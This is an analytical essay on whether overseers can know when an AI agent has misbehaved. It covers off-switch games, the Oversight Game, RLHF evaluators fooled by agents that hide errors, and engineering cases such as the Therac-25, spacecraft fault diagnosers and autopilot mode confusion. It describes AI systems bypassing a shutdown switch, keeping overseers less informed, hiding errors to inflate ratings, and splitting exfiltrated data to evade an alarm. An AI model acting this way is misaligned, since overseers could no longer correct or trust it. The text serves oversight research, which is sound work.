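The overseer who says 12% or 2% has all the information she needs, but her numbers are wrong. As with the agent that inverts its reports, the company only has to learn how to read her numbers, which it can do by moving the threshold to 5%. No such adjustment would help with the overseer who always says 10%.

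The same overseer can also become miscalibrated when the agent changes. If the agent becomes harmful on 30% of days, the overseer's estimate of 10% is too low, and letting the agent run now loses an average of 0.8 a day.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose the engineer's belief about w is wrong with probability 0.1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

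1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance below 5%, she would need an error rate of about 0.005% per step.

Errors are often not independent. If one deployment in a thousand has a flaw that makes the overseer wrong at every step, the error rate per step is 0.1%, and so is the chance of any error in a run. If every run contains exactly one error, that chance is 100%. Both cases average one error per run, as does the case where errors are independent. A company therefore needs to know both the error rate per step and whether errors cluster to work out how safe a whole run is. A long cluster may be much worse than scattered mistakes that the next check corrects.

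### Three weaker requirements

Let P_h(w) be the probability of w given the overseer's local state, q the probability that she actually states, and c the proposition that her belief about w is correct. The original requirement can be weakened in at least three ways:

- **Each step:** G(P_h(w) ≤ ε ∨ P_h(w) ≥ 1 − ε). Her information always makes one answer very likely, so if she believes that answer, she is right with probability at least 1 − ε.
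- **Whole run:** Pr(G c) ≥ 1 − δ. With high probability, she is never wrong during the run.
- **Calibration and detection:** Pr(w | q = x) = x for every x that she states, and Pr(q > 1/6 | w) ≥ d. Her probabilities are accurate, and she stops the agent in at least a fraction d of the cases where she should.

Only the each-step version is still an invariant, since it must hold at every reachable point. If ε is 0 and every possible point has positive probability, it is equivalent to the original requirement. The whole-run version contains an invariant, G c, but allows a fraction δ of runs to break it, so a single bad run doesn't prove that the requirement has failed. Calibration and detection rates are frequencies over many cases, so no single point can satisfy or violate them.

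The each-step version has a serious weakness when breaches are rare, because an agent can pass while hiding all of them. Suppose w again means that the agent left its scope last night, which happens on one night in a hundred, and the agent always reports "clean". P_h(w) is then 1% every morning, so the agent passes with ε = 5%. It fails the whole-run version over 100 nights, because an engineer who trusts the reports is right every night only if there are no breaches, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. It also fails any minimum detection rate, because the engineer detects none of the breaches. A company that adopts the each-step version should therefore add a minimum detection rate, and it can estimate the agent's actual rate through experiments.

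### Counting what the overseer can't rule out

Logicians can also describe partial ignorance without probabilities. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) extends a logic of strategic ability with the Hartley measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities someone can't rule out. In the resulting logic, ATLH, the formula H_h^{≤m} β means the overseer's uncertainty about the statements in β is at most m bits. Zero bits means only one possibility is left, so H_h^{=0}{w} is equivalent to Kw_h w.

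Their main example is a voter who wants to hide her votes on two proposals from someone who is trying to coerce her. There are four possible combinations of votes, so he starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If he finds out only that she voted the same way on both, he still knows neither vote, but his uncertainty has fallen to 1 bit. A formula that only requires him to know neither vote does not detect this leak.

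An overseer is in the coercer's position, except that we want her to succeed. When a truthful agent sends "breach", the engineer can't tell whether it damaged the payroll server, the mail server or both, so her uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The company could require

¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F H_h^{>1}{fault 1, fault 2},

which means that the agent has no strategy that guarantees she will at some time face more than two possibilities.

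ATLH is less useful for a single proposition. Its measure counts possibilities without weighting them by probability, so the engineer has 1 bit of uncertainty about w even if w has only a 1% chance of being true. Shannon entropy would be 1 bit at 50% and 0.08 bits at 1%, but it requires the probabilities that ATLH was designed to do without. Tabatabaei and Jamroga prove that the older logic with K can express everything ATLH can, though some formulas in the older logic have to be exponentially longer.

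### Common p-belief

The probabilistic counterpart of common knowledge is common p-belief. A proposition is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

This makes the problem of the two keys much easier. Suppose the engineer learns of a breach and messages the manager, and 1% of messages get lost. If the message arrives, the manager is certain that both of them know about the breach, and the engineer is 99% sure that it arrived. One delivered message therefore makes the breach common 0.99-belief, whereas no number of unreliable messages would make it common knowledge.

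If she turns her key when she sends the message and he turns his when he receives it, she turns hers alone after 1% of breaches. Suppose stopping the agent gains 5 and turning one key alone loses 100. Her expected gain from turning her key is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95, so she should turn it. But these errors accumulate too, and over 100 breaches there is a 63% chance that she turns her key alone at least once.

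### Off-switch games

In a simpler form of the off-switch game with the two advertising agents, one AI system and one person share the same payoffs. The system can again act at once and so bypass the person's switch, wait for her decision, or switch itself off.

In the original game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the person knows everything relevant and the system is unsure what she wants. If she is rational, the system can do no better than wait for her decision, because she will allow good actions and block bad ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* derives the same result for a system that learns from people's stated preferences. The paper adds that when people are only partly rational, the system stays under their supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

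*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) lets each side have information the other lacks. In its File Deletion Game, a user wants an AI system to delete some files. Only she can see whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI system has written code for one of the two versions, and only it can see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

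| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits, the user has to judge the code by her version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1.

The user and the system do better if the system runs code for 1.0 immediately and waits only when the code is for 2.0. When it waits, the user can infer that the code is for 2.0, so she blocks it if she has 1.0 and allows it if she has 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can do without talking. A system that shares a rational user's goals therefore has a reason to bypass her switch.

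This is the same difficulty faced by the manager and the engineer who each saw one bit. Running the code is a mistake exactly when the two versions differ, and neither the system nor the user can tell that alone. If the system could tell the user which code it had written, it could always wait, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Forcing the system to wait therefore lowers the average by 3/4 when the user lacks this information, but doesn't lower it when she has it. In this game, meeting the knowledge half of the combined requirement removes the system's reason to undermine the other half.

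### When more information means less waiting

Garber and colleagues prove that the system can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's, and need never wait if the person's add nothing to its own. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the paper, shows that between these extremes, telling the person more can make the system wait less. In one example, the user sees either the first digit of her version number or the whole number. When she sees only the first digit, the system always waits and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, the system waits for only one of its two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3.

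Limited communication can have the same effect. In the following game, adapted from one of theirs, all 12 combinations are equally likely and blocking the action is worth 0.

| Person sees | System sees A1 | System sees A2 | System sees A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no messages, the system should always wait, and the person should allow the action only when she sees B4, for an average of 30/12 = 2.5. If the system can send one of two messages, it should use them to distinguish A1 from A2, and act without asking when it sees A3. The average rises to 39.5/12, or about 3.3, but the system waits only two-thirds of the time. With a third message, it could always wait again. In the published version, the last entry in the B3 row is equivalent to +1, which makes always waiting as good as acting alone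 in A3. A slightly larger number breaks the tie. Garber and colleagues let A3 be arbitrarily common and scale the payoffs to match, so the system can also wait much less often than this.

Another of their results concerns what overseers know. Suppose a person ignores what she could infer from being asked. There are three equally likely types of job, and the system sees only whether conditions are good or bad, which are also equally likely. The first type is worth +1 in either case, the second +2 in good conditions and −3 in bad ones, and the third −4. If she can distinguish all three, she allows only the first, for an average of 1/3. If she can recognise only the third, she allows the other two, and the system switches itself off when conditions are bad, for an average of 1/2. So even a system with the same goals as its overseer can gain by keeping her less informed.

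These games have a single round, and asking the person carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also explain that bypassing the switch may be worrying even when it raises the payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies repeated decisions by an agent that its designers can no longer retrain. At each step, a control layer chooses "play" or "ask" for the agent, and at the same time a person chooses "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the choices are "ask" and "oversee". Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead.

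Their main theorem is that if switching from "ask" to "play" in some state benefits the agent, it doesn't harm the person. This depends on two assumptions:

- The game is a Markov potential game. Each side's long-run value is the sum of a shared function Φ and a term that its own choices can't affect.
- The "ask-burden" assumption holds. The person's separate term doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so she gains nothing merely from being asked.

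The switch can't change the agent's separate term, so if the agent benefits, Φ must have risen. The person's value then rises by at least as much as Φ, because her separate term doesn't fall.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give both sides the same reward, and the theorem then follows almost immediately. Overman and Bayati propose a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. They prove that the best joint policy then takes no unsafe action and uses as little oversight as possible. This result requires that someone can check which actions are unsafe in each state and that overseeing can produce a safe alternative.

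In a test on a 15 × 15 grid, a quarter of the open squares became forbidden after the agent was trained. The control layer and a simulated person learned to avoid all violations, though the agent took longer to reach its goal because the person's corrections were random safe moves.

The safety theorem covers only the best joint policy, but the game can also have a bad equilibrium in which the layer always plays and the person always trusts. Neither side gains by changing alone, even if the agent keeps taking unsafe actions, because overseeing a layer that never asks, or asking a person who always trusts, achieves nothing and incurs a penalty. The person also can't stop an agent that doesn't ask, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off fails. The Oversight Game shows how two cooperative parties could save effort, but it is a poor model of an overseer who may need to stop an uncooperative agent.

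### Training on the judgement of people who see only part

These games take the system's goals as given. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements shape what the system learns to do, so their false beliefs can affect it too. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse evaluators who compare pairs of histories but see only part of each. Training then favours whatever looks best to them. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator believes that a screen without errors probably means the installation worked, the agent learns to hide errors.

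Even an evaluator who starts out calibrated can reward an agent for hiding errors. Suppose 30 of every 100 installations fail, a success is worth +1 and a failure −5, and the agent at first hides 8 of the 30 errors. About 10% of the screens that show no error then conceal a failure, so she rates such a screen at 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and a visible error at −5. If the agent learns to hide every error and she keeps rating screens the same way, her average rating rises from about −0.8 to +0.4, while the true average stays at −0.8.

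Lang and colleagues distinguish two faults a policy can have. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes people overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. It shows overjustification if it performs worse in order to keep people from underestimating it, for example by cluttering its output with long logs. The researchers prove that when what people see depends only on what happened, with no random noise, a policy that people rate highest but that is not actually the best must have at least one of these faults.

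The gap disappears if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. She would then lower her rating of an error-free screen to −0.8 as soon as the agent began hiding every error, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. An evaluator whose beliefs were calibrated under last month's policy does not meet the condition, because training changes the policy.

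They also consider correcting for the evaluator's mistakes, assuming that designers know what she believes. Her feedback then sometimes determines her values up to a constant, but in other cases several sets of values fit it equally well. For example, if she always gives hidden failure a 10% chance, her rating of +0.4 could mean that she values success at +1 and hidden failure at −5, or that she values both at +0.4.

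*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes this approach less demanding. Lang and Forré represent an evaluator's beliefs by the strength of a few features, since people don't form probabilities over entire histories. In an earlier experiment, evaluators praised a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If designers knew that the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball, they could reward real grasping instead. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. Designers don't need an exact model of her beliefs if a broader model can represent everything the true one allows. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large AI models, but they haven't tested this. The engineer would also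 still hold the same false beliefs while the agent was running.

### Average guarantees and irreversible harm

Many of these results concern averages. Carey and Everitt, for example, guarantee that people do at least as well on average as the neutral level. A guarantee of this kind may be acceptable for damage that a company can repair, because gains at other times offset the losses.

Suppose instead that each day the agent gains 1 with probability 99.9% and otherwise destroys all the company's records, a loss of 500. The average gain is 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 a day, and the probability of harm is below the threshold of 1/501. By this standard, the engineer is right to let the agent run every morning. But over 1,000 days there is a 63% chance that the agent destroys the records, and if the company then closes, it cannot recover the loss.

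A defender of averages could reply that the loss of 500 should already include everything the company would lose by closing. If it does, the calculation is consistent, and an investor with shares in a thousand such companies might accept it. But the employees of one company might reasonably reject it, since the other companies' gains don't help them.

Giving the prevention of irreversible harm absolute priority over useful work would be too strict. The loss l would then be infinitely larger than the gain g, the threshold g/(g + l) would be 0, and the engineer would have to stop the agent whenever she wasn't certain it was safe. Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority is more practical, because a system can usually detect whether someone has given one.

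For irreversible harm, a limit on the risk over the whole run is more suitable than an average or absolute priority. If the company accepts a 1% chance of losing its records over 1,000 days, the daily risk can be at most about 1 in 100,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 300,000 independent days without a loss. Keeping a backup that the agent can't reach would be much easier and would make the loss reversible.

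## Engineering case studies: a radiotherapy machine, spacecraft and cockpits

Engineers were asking whether the people supervising a machine could tell when something had gone wrong long before machines could write their own reports. Many of those machines were simple enough to describe as a set of states and transitions, so researchers could check whether particular designs met versions of the overseer-knowledge requirement.

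### Sound and adequate knowledge

Moses and Shamo ask two things of an operator's bounded knowledge, written K̂_h. It must be sound, which means that everything she reads from the display or concludes automatically is true, and that each of her rules about the machine holds at every reachable point. It must also be adequate. If "bad" means that the system's current behaviour is unacceptable, adequacy requires soundness together with

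bad → K̂_h bad

at every reachable point.

A faulty warning light makes an operator's knowledge unsound, but an accurate display can still leave it inadequate. Moses and Shamo imagine a designer who cuts costs by giving a pilot a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, she correctly concludes that the wheels aren't up. But they may still be on their way down, and she must not land until they have locked.

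Bounded knowledge combines what the display shows, what the operator concludes automatically and what she can work out by applying her rules once. For example, a pilot about to land sees that the flaps aren't fully extended and the landing gear is up, and concludes automatically that the aircraft isn't ready to land. She then applies one of her rules and concludes that she should climb away and try again.

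In this model, an operator applies her rules only once, so she can't use the conclusion of one rule as the starting point for another. Suppose the engineer who supervises the overnight agent has two rules: an unfamiliar key in the login records means that the agent's credentials have changed, and changed credentials mean that she should stop the agent. If she sees an unfamiliar key, she concludes that the credentials have changed, but not that she should stop the agent. She would reach that second conclusion if the display showed "credentials changed". The model is crude and assumes that she draws each conclusion instantly, but it represents an operator who has all the evidence and still doesn't realize what it implies.

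In a sound system, K̂_h φ implies K_h φ (Theorem 1). As with beliefs that are always correct, this holds because bounded knowledge depends only on the operator's local state. The engineer with the unfamiliar key is a counterexample to the converse.

By contraposition, the theorem gives Corollary 2, which states that if K_h φ is false, no operator in a sound system boundedly knows φ. An analyst can therefore reject an interface by finding one critical pair, without studying its users' psychology. If such a pair exists, no manual or training course can make the operator's knowledge both sound and adequate.

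### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data, then went back and changed it so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine delivered a dose based on the old ones.

In Moses and Shamo's model, the operator's local state consists of whether she has entered or modified the data and whether the machine is not ready, ready or treating. The screen doesn't show whether the machine has processed her changes. The proof compares two runs.

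| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When does the machine process the original data? | while the operator is changing it | before she changes it |
| Does it process the modified data? | no | yes |
| What does the screen show during treatment? | modified data complete, treating | modified data complete, treating |
| Is the treatment acceptable? | no | yes |

The two treatments form a critical pair, so in run 1 the operator doesn't know that the treatment is bad. By Corollary 2, no operator of this machine could have knowledge that was both sound and adequate.

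The formal definition of "bad" needs a small correction. Moses and Shamo write it as "the machine is treating and has not processed modified data", which is also true of an ordinary treatment in which nobody modified the data. Adding "and the operator has modified the data" makes the definition match their description in words, and the proof still works.

The proof also depends on what the operator remembers. In run 2, the machine was ready before she changed the data, so an operator who remembered every earlier screen could probably tell the runs apart. The formal model rules this out because her local state contains only the current screen. In Moses and Shamo's less formal account, the screens match throughout, so memory wouldn't help her.

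Under their proposed repair, after the operator modifies the data, the machine would not proceed and its "ready" indicator would stay red until it had processed the change. The indicator would give her the missing knowledge before treatment began. In the original model, the state becomes bad only when treatment begins, so even an operator with adequate knowledge would learn of the error only once the machine was delivering the wrong dose. Stopping the machine from proceeding would prevent the error even if she didn't look at the indicator.

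Moses and Shamo acknowledge that investigators had already identified the machine's faults, so the case shows that their method can explain a known failure. The method would have revealed the flaw beforehand only if someone had thought to model the processing of edits separately from the screen.

### How soon an alarm must sound

On a spacecraft, the overseer is often a program. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, study programs that read a spacecraft's sensors and raise alarms, so that recovery software can act without waiting for people on the ground. They call the program a "diagnoser" and the system it monitors the "plant".

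An alarm must be correct (it sounds only if the condition it stands for has occurred) and complete (it sounds whenever the condition occurs). These requirements correspond to soundness and adequacy, but they allow for delay. After talking to industrial engineers, Bozzano and colleagues settled on three patterns. The last column shows when the alarm may sound for a fault at step 10, with d = 4.

| Pattern | Correctness: an alarm means that the fault was present | Completeness: a fault triggers an alarm | Alarm for a fault at step 10 |
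|---|---|---|---|
| Exact delay | exactly d steps ago | exactly d steps later | at step 14 |
| Bounded delay | at some point in the last d steps | within d steps | between steps 10 and 14 |
| Finite delay | at some point in the past | eventually | at step 10 or any later step |

If A is the alarm and β is the condition, the bounded pattern is

G(A → O^{≤d} β) ∧ G(β → F^{≤d} A),

where O^{≤d} means "at some point in the last d steps" and F^{≤d} means "at some point in the next d steps".

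These patterns can relax the word "always" in the overseer-knowledge requirement. An overnight agent that reports truthfully each morning fails the original requirement if time is counted in hours. If the night lasts ten hours, the agent meets a bounded version that allows a ten-hour delay. The company must then decide whether ten hours is soon enough. In Bozzano and colleagues' main example, the acceptable delay depends on how long a battery can keep a sensor running after its power supply fails. If the diagnoser raises the alarm within that time, the recovery software has a chance to switch to another battery. The finite-delay pattern sets no deadline, so an alarm raised after the spacecraft is lost would still satisfy it.

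### Whether any diagnoser could succeed

A pattern is diagnosable if the plant's observable events carry enough information for some diagnoser to satisfy it. For exact delay, this requires

G(β → X^d K Y^d β).

Whenever the fault is present, the diagnoser must be able to tell from its observations d steps later (X^d) that the fault was present d steps earlier (Y^d). This is impossible if the fault occurs in one run but not in another, and the observations in both runs are the same until d steps after the fault. Bozzano and colleagues call two such runs a critical pair. A diagnoser that always responds the same way to the same observations must either miss the fault in the first run or raise a false alarm in the second.

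When there is no delay and there is an observation at every step, this condition is equivalent to the overseer-knowledge requirement. It applies only to moments when β is true, which is enough because every critical pair contains such a moment.

A diagnoser can sometimes detect more faults if it can also observe the time. Bozzano and colleagues let the diagnoser keep a record of every event it has observed, but it may not have the time that passed between them. If it also has a clock, a battery's initial charge and the rate at which the battery should drain, it can calculate the expected charge at any moment and detect a reading that disagrees. Similarly, a company could require the overnight agent to send a signal every hour, but an engineer would have to know the time to notice that a signal was missing.

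Requiring every fault to be detectable on every run is often unrealistic. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to turn it on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore define trace diagnosability, which applies to a particular occurrence of a fault on a particular run. The diagnoser must raise the alarm whenever its observations are enough to show that the fault occurred, but it is not required to detect the fault otherwise.

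Their battery example contains both kinds of case. A leak in battery 1 is usually undetectable, because the battery drains during normal use anyway. But if the system switches both sensors to battery 2 while battery 1 is charged, and battery 1 then loses charge, it must be leaking, since nothing is drawing power from it. Detecting this leak requires remembering that battery 1 was charged, so a diagnoser without memory would miss it. For the sensors, the diagnoser can observe only whether their readings differ, so if at most one fault can occur, it can never work out which sensor is wrong.

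An alarm may not need to identify which part has failed. Bozzano and colleagues choose the conditions for an alarm partly based on what repair is available. If the repair is to replace the batteries and sensors as one block, the alarm only has to show that the block is faulty.

### Raising the alarm as soon as possible

An alarm can satisfy bounded delay and still sound later than necessary. If a diagnoser's observations establish the fault after one step and the limit is four, the pattern lets the diagnoser wait another three steps. Maximality rules out this wait by requiring the alarm to be on whenever the diagnoser's observations establish the condition. The condition includes the chosen delay, as in "the fault occurred within the last four steps". Bozzano and colleagues also prove that a correct diagnoser raises an alarm only when its observations establish the condition. If a diagnoser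 is both correct and maximal, its alarm is therefore on exactly when K holds of the condition.

A correct and maximal diagnoser would help an overseer like the engineer whose agent inverted its reports. She had the evidence but misread it. The diagnoser would do the reasoning for her, and she would only have to believe its alarm.

Bozzano and colleagues give a procedure for building such a diagnoser. It starts with the set of states the plant might initially be in. For each possible observation, it computes which states the plant could have reached, including through unobservable events, and keeps only those compatible with the observation. It repeats this until no new sets appear, and attaches an alarm to each set in which the condition is true of every state. The resulting diagnoser has three verdicts: the condition holds, it doesn't hold, or the observations don't determine whether it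 holds. An overseer who receives the third verdict learns that she doesn't know whether w is true, which she never learns from the agent that always sends "clean".

### The spacecraft evaluation

The European Space Agency funded two projects that tested the method. In the first, AUTOGEF, Thales Alenia Space applied it to a case study based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter. Engineers described the spacecraft's normal and faulty behaviour in a formal language and used tables to specify its mission phases and what the sensors could observe in each. They then filled in the alarm patterns, checked which faults were diagnosable, generated a diagnoser and verified it with a model checker. The second, FAME, extended the case study to include the time faults take to spread, and focused on faults that could make the spacecraft lose control of its orientation.

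| | AUTOGEF | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with the plant | when an observable event occurs | at regular intervals |
| Faults | 10, in a system of 11 components | 3, each modelled for two redundant units |
| States in the generated diagnoser | 754 | 2,413 |

The AUTOGEF model had 90 bits of variables, which allow about 10²⁷ combinations, although many of these may be unreachable. The tools could generate and verify a diagnoser for a model of this size, which is good evidence that the approach works beyond textbook examples. However, most of the modelled faults weren't detectable on every run, and Bozzano and colleagues say that this made trace diagnosability crucial. The strict overseer-knowledge requirement would therefore have failed for these faults, even though engineers had chosen the sensors and nothing on board was trying to hide a fault.

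Both projects used finite delay, so the results don't show that the alarms would sound in time. Thales Alenia Space and the agency evaluated the projects positively, but Bozzano and colleagues report no comparison with a hand-designed diagnoser.

### When a pilot's mental model goes wrong

Aircraft autopilots have many modes, and the same action can have different effects in each. Mode confusion happens when the pilot thinks the autopilot is in one mode but it is in another. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions.

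One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 and stay there. The captain armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which ends a climb at the selected altitude. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the capture, since the new mode would complete the level-off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with no altitude at which to stop. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet he said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but it had armed and then disarmed itself. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

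Rushby wrote two small programs to run side by side. One represented the autopilot, with its current mode and whether the capture was armed. The other represented a plausible mental model, in which an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot cancels it. He then stated an invariant:

the pilot expects the climb to stop ↔ (the capture is armed ∨ the autopilot is levelling off).

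A tool called Murφ tried every order of events and found a violation in 0.24 seconds. In that sequence, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears its target altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb.

Leveson and Palmer had found the same problem by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby tested their repair, Murφ found that selecting "hold this altitude" now disarmed the capture, which the pilot would not expect. After he fixed that, Murφ found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, he would think he had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. Once Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, Murφ found no more violations in the model's seven reachable states.

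Rushby's invariant concerns what the pilot believes, which in this example differs from what he could have known. When the capture disarmed, a small window on the instrument panel changed from "ALT" to blank. If we count that window as part of the pilot's local state, he had the evidence he needed, whereas the Therac-25's operator did not. The proof about critical pairs would then reveal no flaw in this cockpit. A company that checks only whether its displays contain the necessary information could therefore approve a design that regularly misleads people.

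Rushby also considered a forgetful pilot, whose mental model could flip at any time from "armed" to "not armed" or back. He added a light that showed whether the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. He then required the mental model to be right only immediately after the pilot acted, because the pilot then needs to predict what the autopilot will do. The design passed this weaker test. The test would not suit the overnight agent, because the engineer's typical failure is to do nothing. If she trusts a false "clean" and never touches the switch, the design would still pass, because the test checks only what follows her actions.

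### Avoiding surprise is not enough

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, define mode confusion more generally, by comparing the machine's behaviour, as the user perceives it, with what she expects. There is no confusion if, in every respect relevant to safety, the machine does only what she considers possible and never fails to do what she considers certain.

They trace mode confusion to four causes. The user may have incorrect knowledge of the machine, leave out something important when she simplifies that knowledge, fail to observe an event, or misapply a correct mental model. Their examples include the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute.

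Their definition allows a user to be uncertain, as long as she knows that she is. This is sensible for avoiding surprises but too weak for oversight. An engineer who thinks every morning that the agent may or may not have left its scope won't be surprised if it has, but she won't know whether to stop it. Bredereke and Lankenau themselves recommend making machines as predictable as possible, because users struggle to track several possibilities at once.

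Sometimes designers can make a false belief harmless instead of correcting it. Bredereke and Lankenau describe a robotic wheelchair that automatically steers around obstacles. A driver who didn't notice the detour would keep the joystick where it was, and the wheelchair would continue in the wrong direction. The designers made the wheelchair return to its original heading after each detour. The driver still doesn't know that it changed modes, but he ends up going where he wanted. This works because the designers could safely guess what he wanted. Such a guess is often harder when the question is whether to stop an AI agent.

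### What the methods assume about the machine

All of these analyses start from a model of how the machine moves between states, which nobody has written down for a learned system. Bozzano and colleagues explain that a monitor can sometimes check observable behaviour without such a model, but needs some information about how the system behaves to infer a hidden condition. The model may also be wrong. Rushby says that he doesn't know whether his autopilot model matches the real autopilot, and that his mental model is only a plausible guess. These problems are less serious for him because he was looking for possible surprises, which someone can then check on the real aircraft. They would be more serious for anyone trying to prove that no surprises remained. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the method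 with simulation to draw on the strengths of both.

The spacecraft method also needs a list of possible faults. Suppose a diagnoser considers only two possibilities, a healthy battery and a leaking one, and a reading rules out the leak. The diagnoser then reports with certainty that there is no fault. If the real fault is a software error that nobody listed, the report is wrong, and the diagnoser's third verdict gives no warning because it covers only uncertainty among the listed possibilities. The Therac-25 analysis has a similar limit. It assumes the machine works as designed, so it exposes a design flaw but doesn't cover a broken "ready" indicator.

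The assumption least likely to hold for an AI agent is that the machine doesn't adapt to its observer. A battery leaks in the same way whether or not a diagnoser is monitoring it, and in Bozzano and colleagues' model the diagnoser can't affect the plant. But suppose the overnight agent copies payroll data to an outside server only in transfers larger than 1 gigabyte, and all legitimate transfers are smaller. An alarm for transfers above 1 gigabyte is then correct and complete. If the agent learns about the alarm and starts sending the data in smaller pieces, the alarm won't detect them.

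An analyst could add this behaviour to the model, but some nights with breaches would look the same as nights without them. Trace diagnosability would not require the diagnoser to detect those breaches. If the agent could disguise every breach, an alarm that never sounded would count as correct, complete and maximal. Bozzano and colleagues recommend checking that each alarm sounds on at least one possible run. This would expose an alarm that was always silent, but not one that caught trivial breaches while the agent hid the serious ones.

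Excusing an undetectable fault is reasonable for a burnt-out bulb, because the bulb can't influence whether anyone turns it on. If an agent can influence what its overseers observe, the company should excuse only breaches the agent couldn't have made detectable. For the rest, the company needs evidence that the agent can't control, such as the outside network's record of what left the building.

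## Verification results: can the requirement be checked for a learned system

Rushby and the spacecraft engineers could check their designs because someone had written down how each machine behaves. A proof that an AI system meets the overseer-knowledge requirement needs three things:

- a behaviour model, which contains every run that the system and its surroundings could produce
- an observation model, which gives what the overseer sees and remembers at each point and, for the belief version, what she infers from it
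- a definition of w that a program can evaluate at each point

In *An Epistemic Strategy Logic (Extended Abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014), a model checker takes as input a finite list of states, with the possible actions and transitions, what each agent observes in each state, and which propositions are true there. It also needs the set of strategies the agents might use. An analyst can mark the states where w is true if w means that the overnight agent left its scope, but she may have no way to decide which states to mark if w depends on what people would want after reflection.

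### Why one log cannot show a violation

Suppose an auditor has a complete log of one deployment, which shows that the agent left its scope on the twelfth night and reported "clean" the next morning. If the log also shows that the engineer believed the report, it proves that the belief version of the requirement failed.

It doesn't prove that the knowledge version failed. The agent might be the one that inverts its reports, in which case it reports "clean" only after a breach, and the engineer's local state determines w. To prove failure, the auditor needs a possible run, even one that never happened, with the same twelve reports but in which the agent stayed within its scope on the twelfth night. She could look for one by restoring a copy of the agent and its surroundings from the evening before, changing something that could really have been different, and rerunning the night.

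A single log can show a violation only if the engineer remembers nothing but the latest report, because two mornings in the same run can then form a critical pair. No collection of logs can prove that the requirement holds, because a critical pair may consist of runs that never happened. Computer scientists call conditions that compare runs in this way hyperproperties.

### Searching for a critical pair

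With a finite model, a program can search for critical pairs by running two copies of the model side by side:

1. It starts the copies in any two initial states that look the same to the engineer.
2. It lets each copy take any step the model allows, but keeps only the combinations in which the engineer receives the same report from both.
3. If w is true in one copy and false in the other, it stops and prints the two histories, which form a critical pair.
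4. If it runs out of new combinations without finding such a case, the requirement holds in the model.

Take the agent that reports truthfully except during software updates, when it always sends "clean". The model has four kinds of night.

| Software update? | Left its scope (w)? | Report |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | "clean" |
| no | yes | "breach" |
| yes | no | "clean" |
| yes | yes | "clean" |

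The search finds a pair on the first night, because an ordinary quiet night and a breach during an update both end in "clean". If the company gives the engineer the update schedule, she can tell those two apart, but a quiet update and an update with a breach still look the same to her. If she also has a tamper-proof network record that shows every breach, she can tell this pair apart too, and the search finds no other pairs.

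If the model has n states, the program visits at most n² combinations, even when the engineer remembers every report. Tests of diagnosability can use the same method. But n can be very large. Ten on/off variables give about a thousand states and a million combinations, while the 90 bits of the spacecraft model could give 10⁵⁴ combinations. Model checkers can avoid listing combinations one by one, but their methods don't always help enough.

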